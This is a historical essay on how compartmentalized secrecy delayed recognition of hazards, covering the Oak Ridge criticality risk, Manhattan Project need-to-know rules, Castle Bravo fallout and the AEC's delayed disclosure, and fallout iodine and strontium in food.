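# Catastrophic side effects discovered late because knowledge was compartmentalized

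## How compartmentalization works, and how to tell whether it delayed a discovery

Compartmentalization divides secret work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. Armies, intelligence services and companies use it to limit how much any one spy, defector or careless employee can give away. But the person who would recognize a danger may never see the facts that point to it, and the people exposed may not know there is anything to ask about. Nuclear fallout, radioactivity in milk, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, the climatic effects of nuclear war, a flaw in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl and the toxicity of the industrial chemicals called PFAS all came to general notice late, and some of the relevant work in each case was secret. People also overlook dangers in work done openly, so a late discovery in a secret program does not by itself show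 that secrecy was to blame. Companies that build AI systems now keep their strongest models, and much of what they learn about them, inside the firm, so compartmentalization could delay the discovery of dangers there too.

### Oak Ridge, 1944

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, enriched its uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Very little information passed between the two. *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes how chemists at Oak Ridge had trouble with a routine measurement of how much uranium-235, the isotope needed for the bomb, their samples contained. Los Alamos kept sending instructions, but the results kept coming out wrong. Emilio Segrè, who led a physics group at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and see what the chemists were doing.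 The Army refused because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information there, but Segrè insisted and got his way. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution and asked whether they planned to handle the enriched product the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

If too much enriched uranium collects in one place, it can start an accidental chain reaction, releasing a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby. In water, far less uranium is enough. Nobody in the plant had considered this. Feynman said that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be, and that the staff under them did not know what the work was for. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2005)*, a chemist recalls handling uranium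 that his employers referred to only by a code name. Borpujari (2021), in a conference paper on the project as an organization, notes that many workers learned its purpose from President Truman's announcement after Hiroshima.

The Army officers who knew more had considered the risk and dismissed it. They had a figure for how much enriched uranium a bomb would need, and they believed the plant would never hold that much at once. The figure did not apply to a tank of solution, but nobody who knew enough physics to see the difference had looked at the tanks. According to Feynman, the officers first responded to Segrè's question by complaining that outside information had upset the staff.

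J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had Segrè go through the whole plant while two groups of theorists calculated how much material could safely collect in one place. Feynman carried the results to Oak Ridge and found things worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed the boxes stored in one room but missed those on the other side of the wall. A lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to give the staff rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. He adapted a line Oppenheimer had given him for emergencies, saying that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how it worked. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed.

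The Oak Ridge engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations, and they designed the new plant so that no single stuck valve could let material build up. When they showed Feynman the blueprints some months later, he could not read them, so he pointed to a symbol that might have been a valve or a window and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the lines on the blueprints and found a real fault. They were able to find it because they now knew what to look for, though Feynman told this as a story about luck.

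Segrè (1993), in his autobiography, *A Mind Always in Motion*, remembered the beginning differently. He wrote that Oppenheimer sent him and a colleague, Richard Dodson, to Oak Ridge specifically to look for this danger, because nobody had checked whether the process might accumulate enough uranium to start a reaction. They had orders to reveal nothing secret but decided that stretching the rules was better than a nuclear disaster. They found several dangerous spots and corrected them. His version does not include the quarrel over measurements or the bottle on wheels, and the two accounts may describe different trips, but they agree on the cause. Segrè wrote that the local chemists had not considered the danger "because of compartmentalization".

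The discrepancy matters because, if Segrè is right, somebody at the center had already thought of the hazard and sent people to look, which is how a compartmentalized program should catch such things. If Feynman is right, the discovery was a by-product of a trip that the security policy forbade. Both men were recalling events from decades earlier, and Feynman, who liked a good story, may have embellished his account. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms only that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. The date of 1944 and the name of the plant, Y-12, appear in Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, a local tourism page based on a newspaper article.

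Knowing the hazard did not guarantee safety either. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Libby Johnson*, a profile of a physicist who helped standardize the field, mentions two researchers who died in accidents with nuclear material at the end of the project. They were Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, who worked at Los Alamos and understood the hazard as well as anyone. In 1958, long after engineers at Y-12 had learned the physics, enriched uranium solution ran into a drum there by mistake and irradiated eight workers.

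### Groves's rules

Before the Army joined the project, the civilian committees that oversaw uranium research from 1940 already required strict compartmentalization, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history. After 1942 the Army, with General Leslie Groves in command, extended it from the laboratories to almost everything. Its regulations gave a person access to classified information only if the job required it, and only to as much as the job required. This rule is now called *need to know*, and under it a security clearance alone is not enough for access. Employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. The Army broke up plant blueprints so that no one reader could make out the whole, and had plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

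Groves compartmentalized the work partly for secrecy. The government wanted to keep Germany from learning of the program and speeding up its own, and it wanted the weapon to be a surprise. In a memoir passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, Groves pointed out that intelligence services work by assembling scraps of information. The project therefore asked newspapers to avoid certain words, and included "yttrium" on the list as a decoy. Groves also believed that compartmentalization kept people at their own jobs. The historian Stanley Goldberg stresses in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves saw the scientists' work as one critical component among many. A physicist's wish to know about everything could therefore look to him like a distraction.

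The weak point of need to know is that someone has to decide in advance who needs what. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. They allowed only data that would benefit the work at both places, named the individuals who could exchange it, and ruled out whole subjects, including production reactors and timetables. Anything the agreements did not cover required special permission from Groves or his district engineer. This arrangement could work for requests that people could foresee. But to see that a chemist in Tennessee needed to hear about neutrons, someone had to know both the physics and how the chemist stored his bottles, and the rules were meant to keep the number of such people small.

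Many of the scientists objected at the time. Segrè recalled that his colleagues considered strict compartmentalization catastrophic for developing a new technology. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly over the policy, which he compared to working with "three hands tied behind your back". The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have recognized eighteen months earlier that uranium-235 was obtainable in bomb quantities if the relevant facts had not been kept in different compartments. Szilard was a committed opponent of the system and his estimate cannot be tested, so it is best read as an opinion.

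Feynman took over a group of young Army technicians who ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant until Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to do so. They then began working nights, improved the procedures and invented some of the programs themselves. They had finished three problems in the previous nine months, and they finished nine in the next three months. These figures are only a rough measure of the effect of telling them, because by Feynman's account the previous supervisor had become absorbed in playing with the machines and had stopped supervising. Still, the technicians could judge whether a result made sense only once they knew, for example, that a higher pressure meant a bigger explosion.

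Secrets also leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), drawing on a declassified official history, counts more than 1,500 leak investigations. A man recruited in 1943 told Manhattan Project Voices, an oral-history collection, that he had guessed the project's purpose after an evening with chemistry journals, and that the FBI visited him the night he said so. Far more seriously, Klaus Fuchs passed what he learned at Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. One can fault the system for failing to stop a spy while it kept chemists ignorant of what was in their tanks. Groves's defenders can answer that Fuchs learned so much because scientists inside Los Alamos talked fairly freely, and that compartmentalizing their work would have kept some information from the Soviets.

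### Restricted Data and trade secrets

After the war, Congress made the secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave the bomb program to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which from 1947 to 1975 made and tested nuclear weapons and also judged their hazards. It also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissionable material and on its use for power, except what the AEC decided it could safely release. Ordinary *classification*, a government's legal restriction on who may see information, begins when an official decides that something needs protection. Restricted Data requires no such decision, and lawyers describe it as "born secret". Congress also told the AEC to encourage scientific exchange, and the AEC declassified a great deal. But someone had to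 make the case for each release to the AEC, which was also running the program.

Companies achieve a similar result by other means, called *proprietary secrecy* here. In American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, which requires publication and eventually expires, a trade secret lasts for as long as its owner can keep it. Confidentiality agreements bind employees and contractors, and sometimes people who have settled a lawsuit. Often a company needs no legal device, because it can withhold a worrying test result that it has no duty to report.

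Proprietary secrecy is a weaker barrier than government classification in one way. A trade secret gives its owner no claim against an outsider who finds the same thing independently, so a university chemist who detects a company's compound in a river is free to publish. The US government, by contrast, has tried to stop outsiders from publishing Restricted Data they worked out for themselves. In 1979 it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had put together without access to classified documents, and it gave up only after similar material appeared elsewhere. But company secrets are harder to get released in another way, because no official has the job of reviewing them. Since 2016 federal law has protected employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected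 violation of law, but it is little use to someone who has found a danger that no law forbids.

### Three dates and a counterfactual

Establishing three dates helps to determine what effect secrecy had in a given case. *First evidence* is the date when someone inside the program had data or a calculation pointing to the danger. *Correct explanation* is the date when someone understood the danger well enough to judge its size. *Public recognition* is the date when the people at risk, or those acting for them, could learn of the danger and respond.

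Even at Oak Ridge, the dates are debatable. Segrè had belonged to the group in Rome that discovered how neutrons behave in water and published it in 1934. But nobody on the project had applied this knowledge to the plant, so the first evidence should be dated to 1944, on Segrè's visit or shortly before it. The theorists' calculations provided the correct explanation soon afterwards. Public recognition came at Feynman's meeting, if the managers and engineers count as representing the workers, many of whom did not learn what they had been making until August 1945. No accident happened between the first evidence and the meeting.

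Dates measure a delay, but to tell whether compartmentalization caused it, one has to ask whether people would have recognized the danger sooner if the information had been open. "Open" can mean several things. At Oak Ridge, a roomful of engineers needed to hear a lecture, and nothing had to be published. For another danger, the information might have to reach scientists in a different field or families living downwind. Good evidence is scarce, but some cases help. Sometimes the barrier was removed, and one can see how quickly people recognized the danger. Sometimes outsiders with no access reached the same result on their own, which suggests that secrecy was not causing much of a delay. And sometimes insiders had all the data and still missed the danger.

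A late discovery can also have causes other than compartmentalization. The science may not have existed yet, so that no one could have understood the danger. Professional habit may have hidden it, as when a chemist looks at a bottle of uranium solution and thinks about corrosion and poisoning. Someone may have made a plain error, such as the Army's reassuring estimate. The facts may have been available, but nobody with the power to act cared enough about the people affected. Or someone may have understood the danger and deliberately hidden it from those who would object. In that case secrecy is the means, and the cause is the motive for hiding the danger, perhaps liability or embarrassment. Real cases mix these causes. Habit and error both contributed at Oak Ridge, but one frank talk soon corrected both, which is a fair reason to put most of the blame there on secrecy.

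The remedy also depends on whether insiders saw the danger. If nobody saw it, the correct explanation comes late, and it would have helped to have more people looking, preferably with different training. If insiders saw it but did not pass it on, the explanation comes early, but years may go by before the danger is publicly recognized. Adding experts to the secret program would not shorten that delay, but a duty to warn or a protected way to speak out might. Compartmentalization can also produce a danger that nobody saw even though somebody knew each piece of it, as happened at Oak Ridge. The wartime fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was a different case, because the physicists in the secret circle raised it themselves. Another different case was Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test, whose fallout reached people who had no part in the program.

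Any collection of such cases is a skewed sample. It omits most dangers that insiders caught early and fixed quietly, because few people write memoirs about them, and this makes secrecy look worse than it is. It also omits every danger that someone successfully concealed, which has the opposite effect.

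## Fallout from the Bravo test, 1954

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a central Pacific territory it governed for the United Nations. Within hours, radioactive dust from the test, code-named Bravo, was falling on islanders, American weathermen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Unlike the chemists at Oak Ridge, the people in charge knew about the hazard. They had measured fallout at earlier tests and had staff assigned to predict it. The prediction was badly wrong, and the government then withheld the extent of the contamination from the public for eleven months.

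### What the program knew beforehand

A nuclear weapon that explodes high in the air leaves its radioactive products on very fine particles, which can stay up for weeks or months. They lose most of their radioactivity and spread around the world before they come down. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up huge amounts of soil or rock, and the radioactive material sticks to coarse grains that fall downwind within hours, while still intensely radioactive. The historian Wellerstein (2013) points out in *Castle Bravo revisited* that coral is about the worst surface for this, because it breaks up easily into pieces big enough to fall fast.

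The first nuclear test, Trinity, had already shown the danger of fallout on a small scale in New Mexico in July 1945. Two Los Alamos physicists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of fallout beforehand, and the Army sent out monitors and kept trucks ready to evacuate ranches. The monitors found their highest readings in a canyon about twenty miles from the explosion, then discovered a family nearby whom the planners had missed. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, advised Groves to hold any further test of that size where nobody lived within about 150 miles. Bravo was more than 600 times as powerful as Trinity, and the people of Rongelap Atoll lived about 125 miles from it.

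By 1954 the planners had a more recent test to guide them, but it misled them. In November 1952 they had exploded Mike, a device with a yield of 10.4 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), at Eniwetok, west of Bikini. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), the fullest account, is by two government scientists and mostly defends the task force that ran the tests. The planners were very careful with Mike, removing their own staff from the atoll and taking the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited place, aboard a ship. Afterwards they could account for only about 5 percent of the debris. Many of them concluded that the rest had risen into the stratosphere, the calm upper layer of the atmosphere, and stayed there. Wellerstein's plainer explanation is that the fallout blew over open sea while the monitoring was done from islands.

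In March 1953 the task force's weather officer, Elbert Pate, recommended paying less attention to the wind. He argued that debris from very large explosions would be trapped far overhead. His superiors refused because nobody had proved this. But the planners of the 1954 tests, who were also short of money, decided that the worries before Mike had been unrealistic and that they should make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from its upper part. His colleagues calculated that such particles would take more than twelve hours to come down and would by then be too weak and scattered to hurt anyone.

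Several months before Bravo, scientists at the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory also predicted the fallout from the planned Pacific tests by scaling up the pattern from a 1.1-kiloton surface explosion in Nevada. Their map showed the inhabited atolls far from any dangerous fallout. After Bravo, Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer who studied fallout, claimed that such an extrapolation would have stopped the test. Kunkle and Ristvet cite the laboratory's map in reply. The map refutes his claim, but it is a weak defense of the program, because the planners were relying on one explosion less than a ten-thousandth the size of Bravo, set off in desert soil, and on another whose debris they had mostly failed to find.

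### The test

The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. They had assumed that one ingredient of the fuel would contribute little to the explosion, but it contributed a great deal. Kunkle and Ristvet report that 15 megatons was still within the upper limit the designers had given the task force, although popular accounts often blame the accident on the designers' error. The designers had thought the upper limit unlikely to be reached, but the task force's policy was to protect people against it and equipment against the most likely yield.

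A smaller explosion would have produced less fallout, but probably still too much. Kunkle and Ristvet note that a 7-megaton test in April sent up a cloud almost as high as Bravo's. In May the task force fired a 13.5-megaton device from a barge in the lagoon, and according to their table of doses, Rongelap received about a hundredth of the radiation it had received from Bravo. Yield alone therefore cannot explain Rongelap's exposure, and the reef and the winds mattered a great deal.

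General Percy Clarkson, who commanded the task force, and Alvin Graves, its scientific director, heard the final wind forecast at midnight. Winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet were light and variable. To be cautious, the forecasters assumed a 10-knot wind toward the east, so their plot pointed toward Rongelap and Rongerik, a neighboring atoll with an American weather station. The officers specifically considered Rongelap, but they judged that the dust would need 12 to 15 hours to get there and would fall out on the way, so they went ahead. Conditions had been somewhat better on February 27 and 28, when the device was ready, but Clarkson was under orders not to fire before March 1.

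The forecasters had built safety margins into their calculation. They counted twelve hours of fallout instead of the previous six, included finer particles than usual, and widened the danger zone on each side. But they assumed the dust would fall from a column 15 miles wide. The top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles, and coarse coral fell out of it. Because the dust fell from so wide an area, Rongelap was in its path even though the wind forecast was roughly right.

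The bomb went off at 6:45 in the morning. At about ten, people on Rongelap noticed a fine powder falling. It whitened their hair and stuck to their skin, and Billiet Edmond, the island's schoolteacher, saw the leaves of the coconut trees turn white. On Rongerik, an automatic instrument began to register radiation at 1:18 in the afternoon, and by 2:50 it was off its scale. The weathermen reported the reading, as instructed, but nobody had taught them what it meant, and one called the device "one screwy recorder". The AEC laboratory that had installed the instruments later called the use of untrained operators a "particularly gratifying achievement".

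The message reached the command ship at about four. The officers doubted the reading and waited, because these instruments often broke down and an aircraft that was supposed to be near Rongerik had just reported clean air. They did not learn until days later that the crew had changed its route and had never flown near Rongerik. On the evening the message arrived, a second aircraft found contamination, and at eight the officers asked for a night survey of the northern islands. The Navy evacuated the people of Rongelap on March 3, two days after the powder began to fall.

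Over those two days the islanders slept, ate and drank in the fallout. Water from Rongelap contained 2 to 25 times the AEC's working limit for radioactivity. Anyone who had stayed on the island would have received about 180 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure then in use) from Bravo, much of it before the evacuation because fallout weakens quickly. About 100 roentgens makes some people sick, and about 400 kills roughly half of those exposed. On Utirik, 315 miles from the explosion, someone who stayed would have received 22 roentgens. The task force evacuated Utirik too, but not Ailuk. Estimates for Ailuk range from 5 to 13 roentgens, above the task force's limit of 3.9 for its own personnel. The task force moved a total of 236 islanders and 28 Americans.

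The 23 men of the *Lucky Dragon*, a tuna boat, were also under the cloud. They had no warning of the test, because the government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. Their boat was 14 miles outside the official Danger Area, and American patrols had failed to spot it. The task force had drawn the area's boundary to keep foreign observers from learning how large the explosions were, but mariners could reasonably assume that it marked where the danger ended. Later research put the crew's exposure at about 290 roentgens. One crewman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of liver disease. Radiation may have aggravated it, and Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that his medical treatment may have contributed.

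### What the AEC said in March

On March 11, after an Ohio newspaper published a serviceman's letter, the AEC announced that it had moved 28 Americans and 236 islanders during a routine test. It said they had been exposed to some radioactivity but had no burns and were well. Within days, many of the Rongelap people developed skin burns. The *Lucky Dragon* reached its home port on March 14, and the condition of its crew soon became world news.

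Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, spoke to reporters at the White House on March 31. He said that the wind had shifted and carried the fallout over the islands, that the boat must have been well inside the Danger Area, and that the fishermen's skin injuries probably came from the chemical action of the coral dust. He alarmed people anyway by saying that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city, but he did not tell them how far away the fallout could kill.

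Much of what Strauss said about the accident on March 31 was wrong, and the AEC had better information. Within a week of the test, analysts had worked out that the fallout came from the wide top of the cloud. General Kenneth Fields, who directed the AEC's military work, explained this to its scientific advisers on April 2. On April 9 the task force told headquarters that the winds had differed only slightly from the forecast. Kunkle and Ristvet think that Strauss may have relied on an early report of a very narrow strip of fallout, in which case he was honestly mistaken. But the AEC was still blaming an unexpected shift in the wind almost a year later. That made Bravo sound like bad luck, when the correct explanation implied that any very large explosion on the ground could contaminate places more than 100 miles away, which mattered to everyone who lived near a possible target.

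### Planning to empty the cities

The agency that most needed the figures was the Federal Civil Defense Administration, which was responsible for helping Americans survive an attack. Its head, Val Peterson, had given up on public shelters in 1953 because he thought large bombs would turn them into deathtraps. The next year he committed the agency to evacuating cities, as the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961) recounts. He wrote that people had to "dig, die, or get out", and getting out might require four to six hours of warning. The plan would work only if people were safe once they were beyond the blast and heat, and Bravo had shown that they could still be in the much larger area endangered by fallout.

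It is not entirely clear how much Peterson's agency knew. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history written for the agency's successor, found that Peterson's agency understood the seriousness of fallout by mid-1954 and began to allow for it in planning. But in a recorded interview that October, Peterson indicated that the agency still could not plan realistically because the facts were secret. These accounts could both be true if a few officials at headquarters knew the rough scale but could not use it. The law gave states and cities the main responsibility for civil defense, and Peterson later told Congress that he had been unable to tell them how large the problem was. In November his agency sent local officials a method for estimating which way fallout would travel, but still no official figures for how far it could go.

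Early in 1955, just after a decision not to release a statement on fallout that the AEC had prepared, Peterson protested in letters to Strauss. He wrote that local planners had only press reports, which ranged from accounts of fishermen surviving at 80 miles to predictions of death many hundreds of miles away. He added that the data had been available for nearly a year and the government had done nothing to tell Americans how big the problem was. He asked to at least send a bulletin to state and local officials, without a press release. The letters survive in a file that the AEC's secretary circulated to its commissioners (McCool, 1955).

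The harm done by the delay is harder to assess. No attack came, so nobody died on a contaminated evacuation route. The information also changed less than one might expect once it was released. Peterson went on promoting evacuation, and his agency spent about $12.8 million on state "survival plans" that the House Committee on Government Operations considered flawed from the start. The government did not adopt a national policy on fallout shelters until 1958. Secrecy kept the information from local planners for most of a year, but the slow response after that had other causes, including the price of shelters and Peterson's convictions.

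### What outsiders worked out

Japan had no law on atomic secrecy, and its scientists had access to the contaminated fishing boat. Chemists at the University of Tokyo under Kenjiro Kimura analyzed ash from its deck and published their findings. That summer a Japanese research ship, the *Shunkotsu Maru*, found radioactive water and fish over a wide stretch of the Pacific. American specialists who had come to help treat the crew refused, for security reasons, to tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained. Meanwhile, the American embassy complained that the Japanese were uncooperative and asked whether any of the fishermen had Communist connections, though none did.

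In the United States, Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and now wrote about civil defense, used the public reports to argue in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1954 that one such bomb could spread dangerous fallout over thousands of square miles. His conclusion was sound, as the AEC gave a figure of about 7,000 square miles three months later. But he was one of several writers with conflicting numbers, so his estimate could not give a mayor grounds to rewrite a city's plans.

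Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the Manhattan Project during the war, used data from Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese biophysicist who had examined the boat. Rotblat concluded that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission, which leaves radioactive debris, so the weapon was far dirtier than the public thought a hydrogen bomb would be. He published this in the spring of 1955. Wellerstein gives the fission share as 10 of the 15 megatons.

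These results suggest that the facts could have stayed hidden for a long time if no boat had been there. The Marshall Islands were closed to most outsiders, and the AEC controlled the measurements. Without the ash, Kimura and Rotblat would have had very little to study, and the public would have heard only the reassuring announcement of March 11.

### The statement of February 1955

The AEC finally published an account on February 15, 1955. Strauss (1955), in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, described a cigar-shaped area of contamination stretching about 220 miles downwind and up to 40 miles wide. Over some 7,000 square miles, survival might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. The AEC's estimates assumed that people stayed outdoors for 36 hours and took no precautions:

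| Distance downwind | Estimated threat to people in the open |
|---|---|
| Up to about 140 miles | Life-threatening to nearly everyone, in a belt up to 20 miles wide |
| About 160 miles | Life-threatening to about half (500 roentgens) |
| About 190 miles | Life-threatening to 5 to 10 percent (300 roentgens) |
| 220 miles or more | Deaths unlikely |

The highest measurement outside Bikini was 2,300 roentgens, on uninhabited land in the northwest of Rongelap Atoll. Farther south in the same atoll, it was 150 roentgens. The villagers therefore survived because of where on the atoll they lived. The outline of the cigar-shaped fallout pattern was partly guesswork, since the fallout had missed the rafts set out to collect it. Other reconstructions by government laboratories were wider or longer.

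Strauss also said that the first floor of a wooden house would halve the radiation, a basement would cut it to about a tenth, and a storm cellar under three feet of earth would cut it to one five-thousandth. He advised people to treat any dust or ash that fell within hours of a nuclear explosion as radioactive, wash it off, change their clothes and keep it out of their food. This advice would have been useful on Rongelap and on the *Lucky Dragon*. In April 1954 representatives of the Marshall Islanders had petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to have the United States teach the islanders how to protect themselves. In a draft reply, American officials called the petitioners' suggestions "eminently reasonable".

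The rest of the document was reassuring. It estimated that the average American's exposure from all tests so far was about equal to one chest X-ray, and dismissed the radioactive iodine and strontium in distant fallout as insignificant. The statement appeared as a new series of tests was beginning in Nevada, and added to public worry about testing.

### Which failure secrecy explains

Three things went wrong, and secrecy played a different part in each. The people who got the yield wrong had all the information that existed, but they were working on a new kind of device and misjudged something nobody had yet measured. An outside physicist might have questioned their assumption, though there is no evidence that one would have. The error also did not by itself put fallout on Rongelap.

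The decision to fire without moving the islanders was the more serious mistake. Wellerstein considers the disaster avoidable even with the uncertainties about yield and weather. Kunkle and Ristvet reply, in effect, that the officers followed a cautious procedure but their model of the cloud was wrong. They are persuasive about the wind. But the planners had given up the precaution they took before Mike because they had not found Mike's debris, which was a poor reason to believe the debris was harmless. Plank's warning had reached Graves, so this was mainly a failure by people with access to the secret information to reason well from limited data. Sharing that information more widely might have helped somewhat, since geologists knew that coarse ash from a high eruption cloud falls within hours, and one of them might have asked about coral.

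Secrecy added to the harm once the officers had decided. Because of it, the fishermen did not know the date of the test, and the boundary they were given was drawn for security rather than safety. The islanders did not know what the powder was. General information about fallout had been public since the AEC's 1950 handbook, so the weathermen's ignorance, though similar to that at Oak Ridge, seems to have resulted from convenience.

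The AEC understood the danger during the eleven months of silence, so ending the delay required only a decision to publish. Apart from Plank's letter, the first evidence dates from the afternoon of March 1, 1954, and the correct explanation from about a week later. Public recognition of the scale of the fallout came in February 1955, at least in the United States.

The officials had several reasons for not doing so. They wanted to protect information about the weapon, and the Eisenhower administration had tried to keep even the word "thermonuclear" out of public discussion. They also feared the reaction abroad, where Prime Minister Nehru of India was calling for a halt to testing. Peterson's letters mention officials' fear that the AEC's statement would have a dramatic effect around the world. The letters also show that by early 1955 Strauss himself was trying to get the data released, so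 officials above him may have caused the last part of the delay. Officials repeatedly worried about bad publicity. In May 1954 the AEC's medical staff reported that some of the fishermen might die, and Congress's atomic energy committee was asked to keep the report quiet because of "unfavorable repercussions". When an American cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan that summer, the State Department decided not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo.

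The concern about the weapon had some basis, since Rotblat did learn something about its workings from the ash. That could justify withholding the ash's composition, even though this hindered the men's doctors, but not withholding a map of the fallout. When the AEC did publish the distances and doses, it left out the composition of the debris, and it could have done the same in the spring of 1954 with rougher numbers. Secrecy therefore explains this third failure almost completely, and most of that secrecy came from fear of the political consequences.

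The Marshall Islanders waited much longer. As a boy, Tony de Brum had watched an American ship survey his home atoll, Likiep, in the week after Bravo. In May 1979, by then a Marshallese senator, he asked the US government for the results. Officials confirmed the visit but told him that they had no record of any measurements, though the measurements existed. Kunkle and Ristvet blame poor research rather than classification, noting that a report on fallout across the islands had been available, with some deletions, since 1959. By their own account, however, the government did not declassify the part of the task force's records containing the analysis of the Likiep samples until June 1979, the month after de Brum asked.

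## Radioactive iodine and strontium in food

The fallout on Rongelap was thick enough to see, but most people who took in radioactive material from nuclear tests noticed nothing, because it reached them in small amounts through food, especially milk. In 1951 the AEC began exploding bombs above ground in Nevada, upwind of most of the country, and some of the debris came down in every mainland state. Two substances in it, iodine-131 and strontium-90, were especially dangerous because the body stores them. AEC scientists recognized the danger of strontium early and studied it in secret. They mostly overlooked iodine until 1962, although researchers had published much of the explanation years before.

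### From pasture to thyroid and bone

Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so almost all of it is gone within three months. It settles on grass, and a cow that eats the grass passes some of the iodine into her milk. The level in the milk peaks about four days after the fallout arrives, then halves roughly every five days. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, needs iodine to make hormones and takes up the radioactive kind as readily as the ordinary kind. An infant's thyroid weighs about 2 grams, a tenth as much as an adult's, so the same amount of iodine gives it a far larger dose. Small children also drink more milk than adults. They get most of the dose within weeks, but any resulting cancer may take decades to appear.

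Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years and behaves chemically like calcium. It lands on leaves and soil, and plants keep absorbing it through their roots for years. People eat it in grain, vegetables and milk, and the body builds some of it into bone, especially growing bone. It then irradiates the bone and marrow for years, which can cause bone cancer or leukemia.

### Gabriel, Sunshine and the baby teeth

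In 1949 the AEC began a secret paper study, Project Gabriel, to estimate how many nuclear explosions it would take to contaminate the world dangerously. Its analysts identified strontium-90 as the main long-term threat, but they had almost no measurements of it. In the summer of 1953 a group under the chemist Willard Libby met at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and planned how to get them. In the resulting program, Project Sunshine, laboratories in Chicago and New York analyzed soil, milk, cheese and human bones from around the world. The researchers particularly wanted the bones of stillborn babies and young children, which had formed while fallout was coming down. They told doctors abroad that they were studying natural radioactivity, and they generally did not ask the families for permission. At a closed meeting in January 1955, Libby said that anyone who was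 good at "body snatching" would be serving the country.

Libby, by then one of the AEC's commissioners, began publishing results in 1955 and 1956. Early in 1957 a group at Columbia University reported in *Science* that the average person had about 0.12 picocuries (trillionths of a curie, the unit of radioactivity) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in the skeleton. That was about one ten-thousandth of the limit for radiation workers, although young children had several times the average. The group traced the strontium from soil through plants and milk to people. The main findings stayed secret for only a few years, but the transcript of Libby's remark was not released until 1995.

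Meanwhile the AEC was misinforming Congress about strontium in food. Its public report of January 1953 included 49 pages on the safety of the Nevada tests, according to Physics Today's *AEC Semiannual Report* (1953). The report described what happens to strontium that cattle eat, but the only possible hazard to people it named was swallowing splinters of bone in meat. Martin Biles, an AEC safety official, defended the agency's record in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reply to Questions Raised by Dr. Isbin* (1969). He wrote that there was no reason to hurry because Libby had found very little strontium in fetal bones by the end of 1952. Levels were also low when the AEC first measured strontium in milk, in late 1953 and early 1954. These findings explain the lack of urgency, but not how the AEC could rule out every route except bone splinters before it had tested any milk.

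In 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents of St. Louis that included the biologist Barry Commoner, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth so that it could measure the strontium-90 in them. It eventually collected about 300,000 teeth and needed no secret information to do the work. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 was rising in the teeth of children born from 1954 on. Children born in 1963 were later found to have about 50 times as much as those born in 1950. Because children keep their front teeth until they are about six or seven, the evidence came years after the exposure, and by then the AEC had published its own bone measurements. The teeth also could not show exposure to iodine-131, which decays long before a tooth falls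 out. The survey was valuable mainly as a check by people who did not work for the agency running the tests.

### What the AEC told film makers

Radiation far too weak to make anyone ill can spoil photographic film. Kodak had already had trouble with radium in recycled cardboard, so it arranged for a mill in Indiana to make its packaging from selected materials. In August 1945 it still found spots on X-ray film. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced them to strawboard that a mill on the Wabash River had produced on August 6, and concluded that the contamination came from an atomic explosion. It was fallout from the Trinity test, about 1,000 miles away. Webb may have found this easier to guess because a Kodak subsidiary had run the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. According to ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*, he knew the information was sensitive and waited until 1949 to publish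 it. But a consultant at Los Alamos had written to him about it in 1947, so someone at the weapons laboratory knew by then how far fallout could travel.

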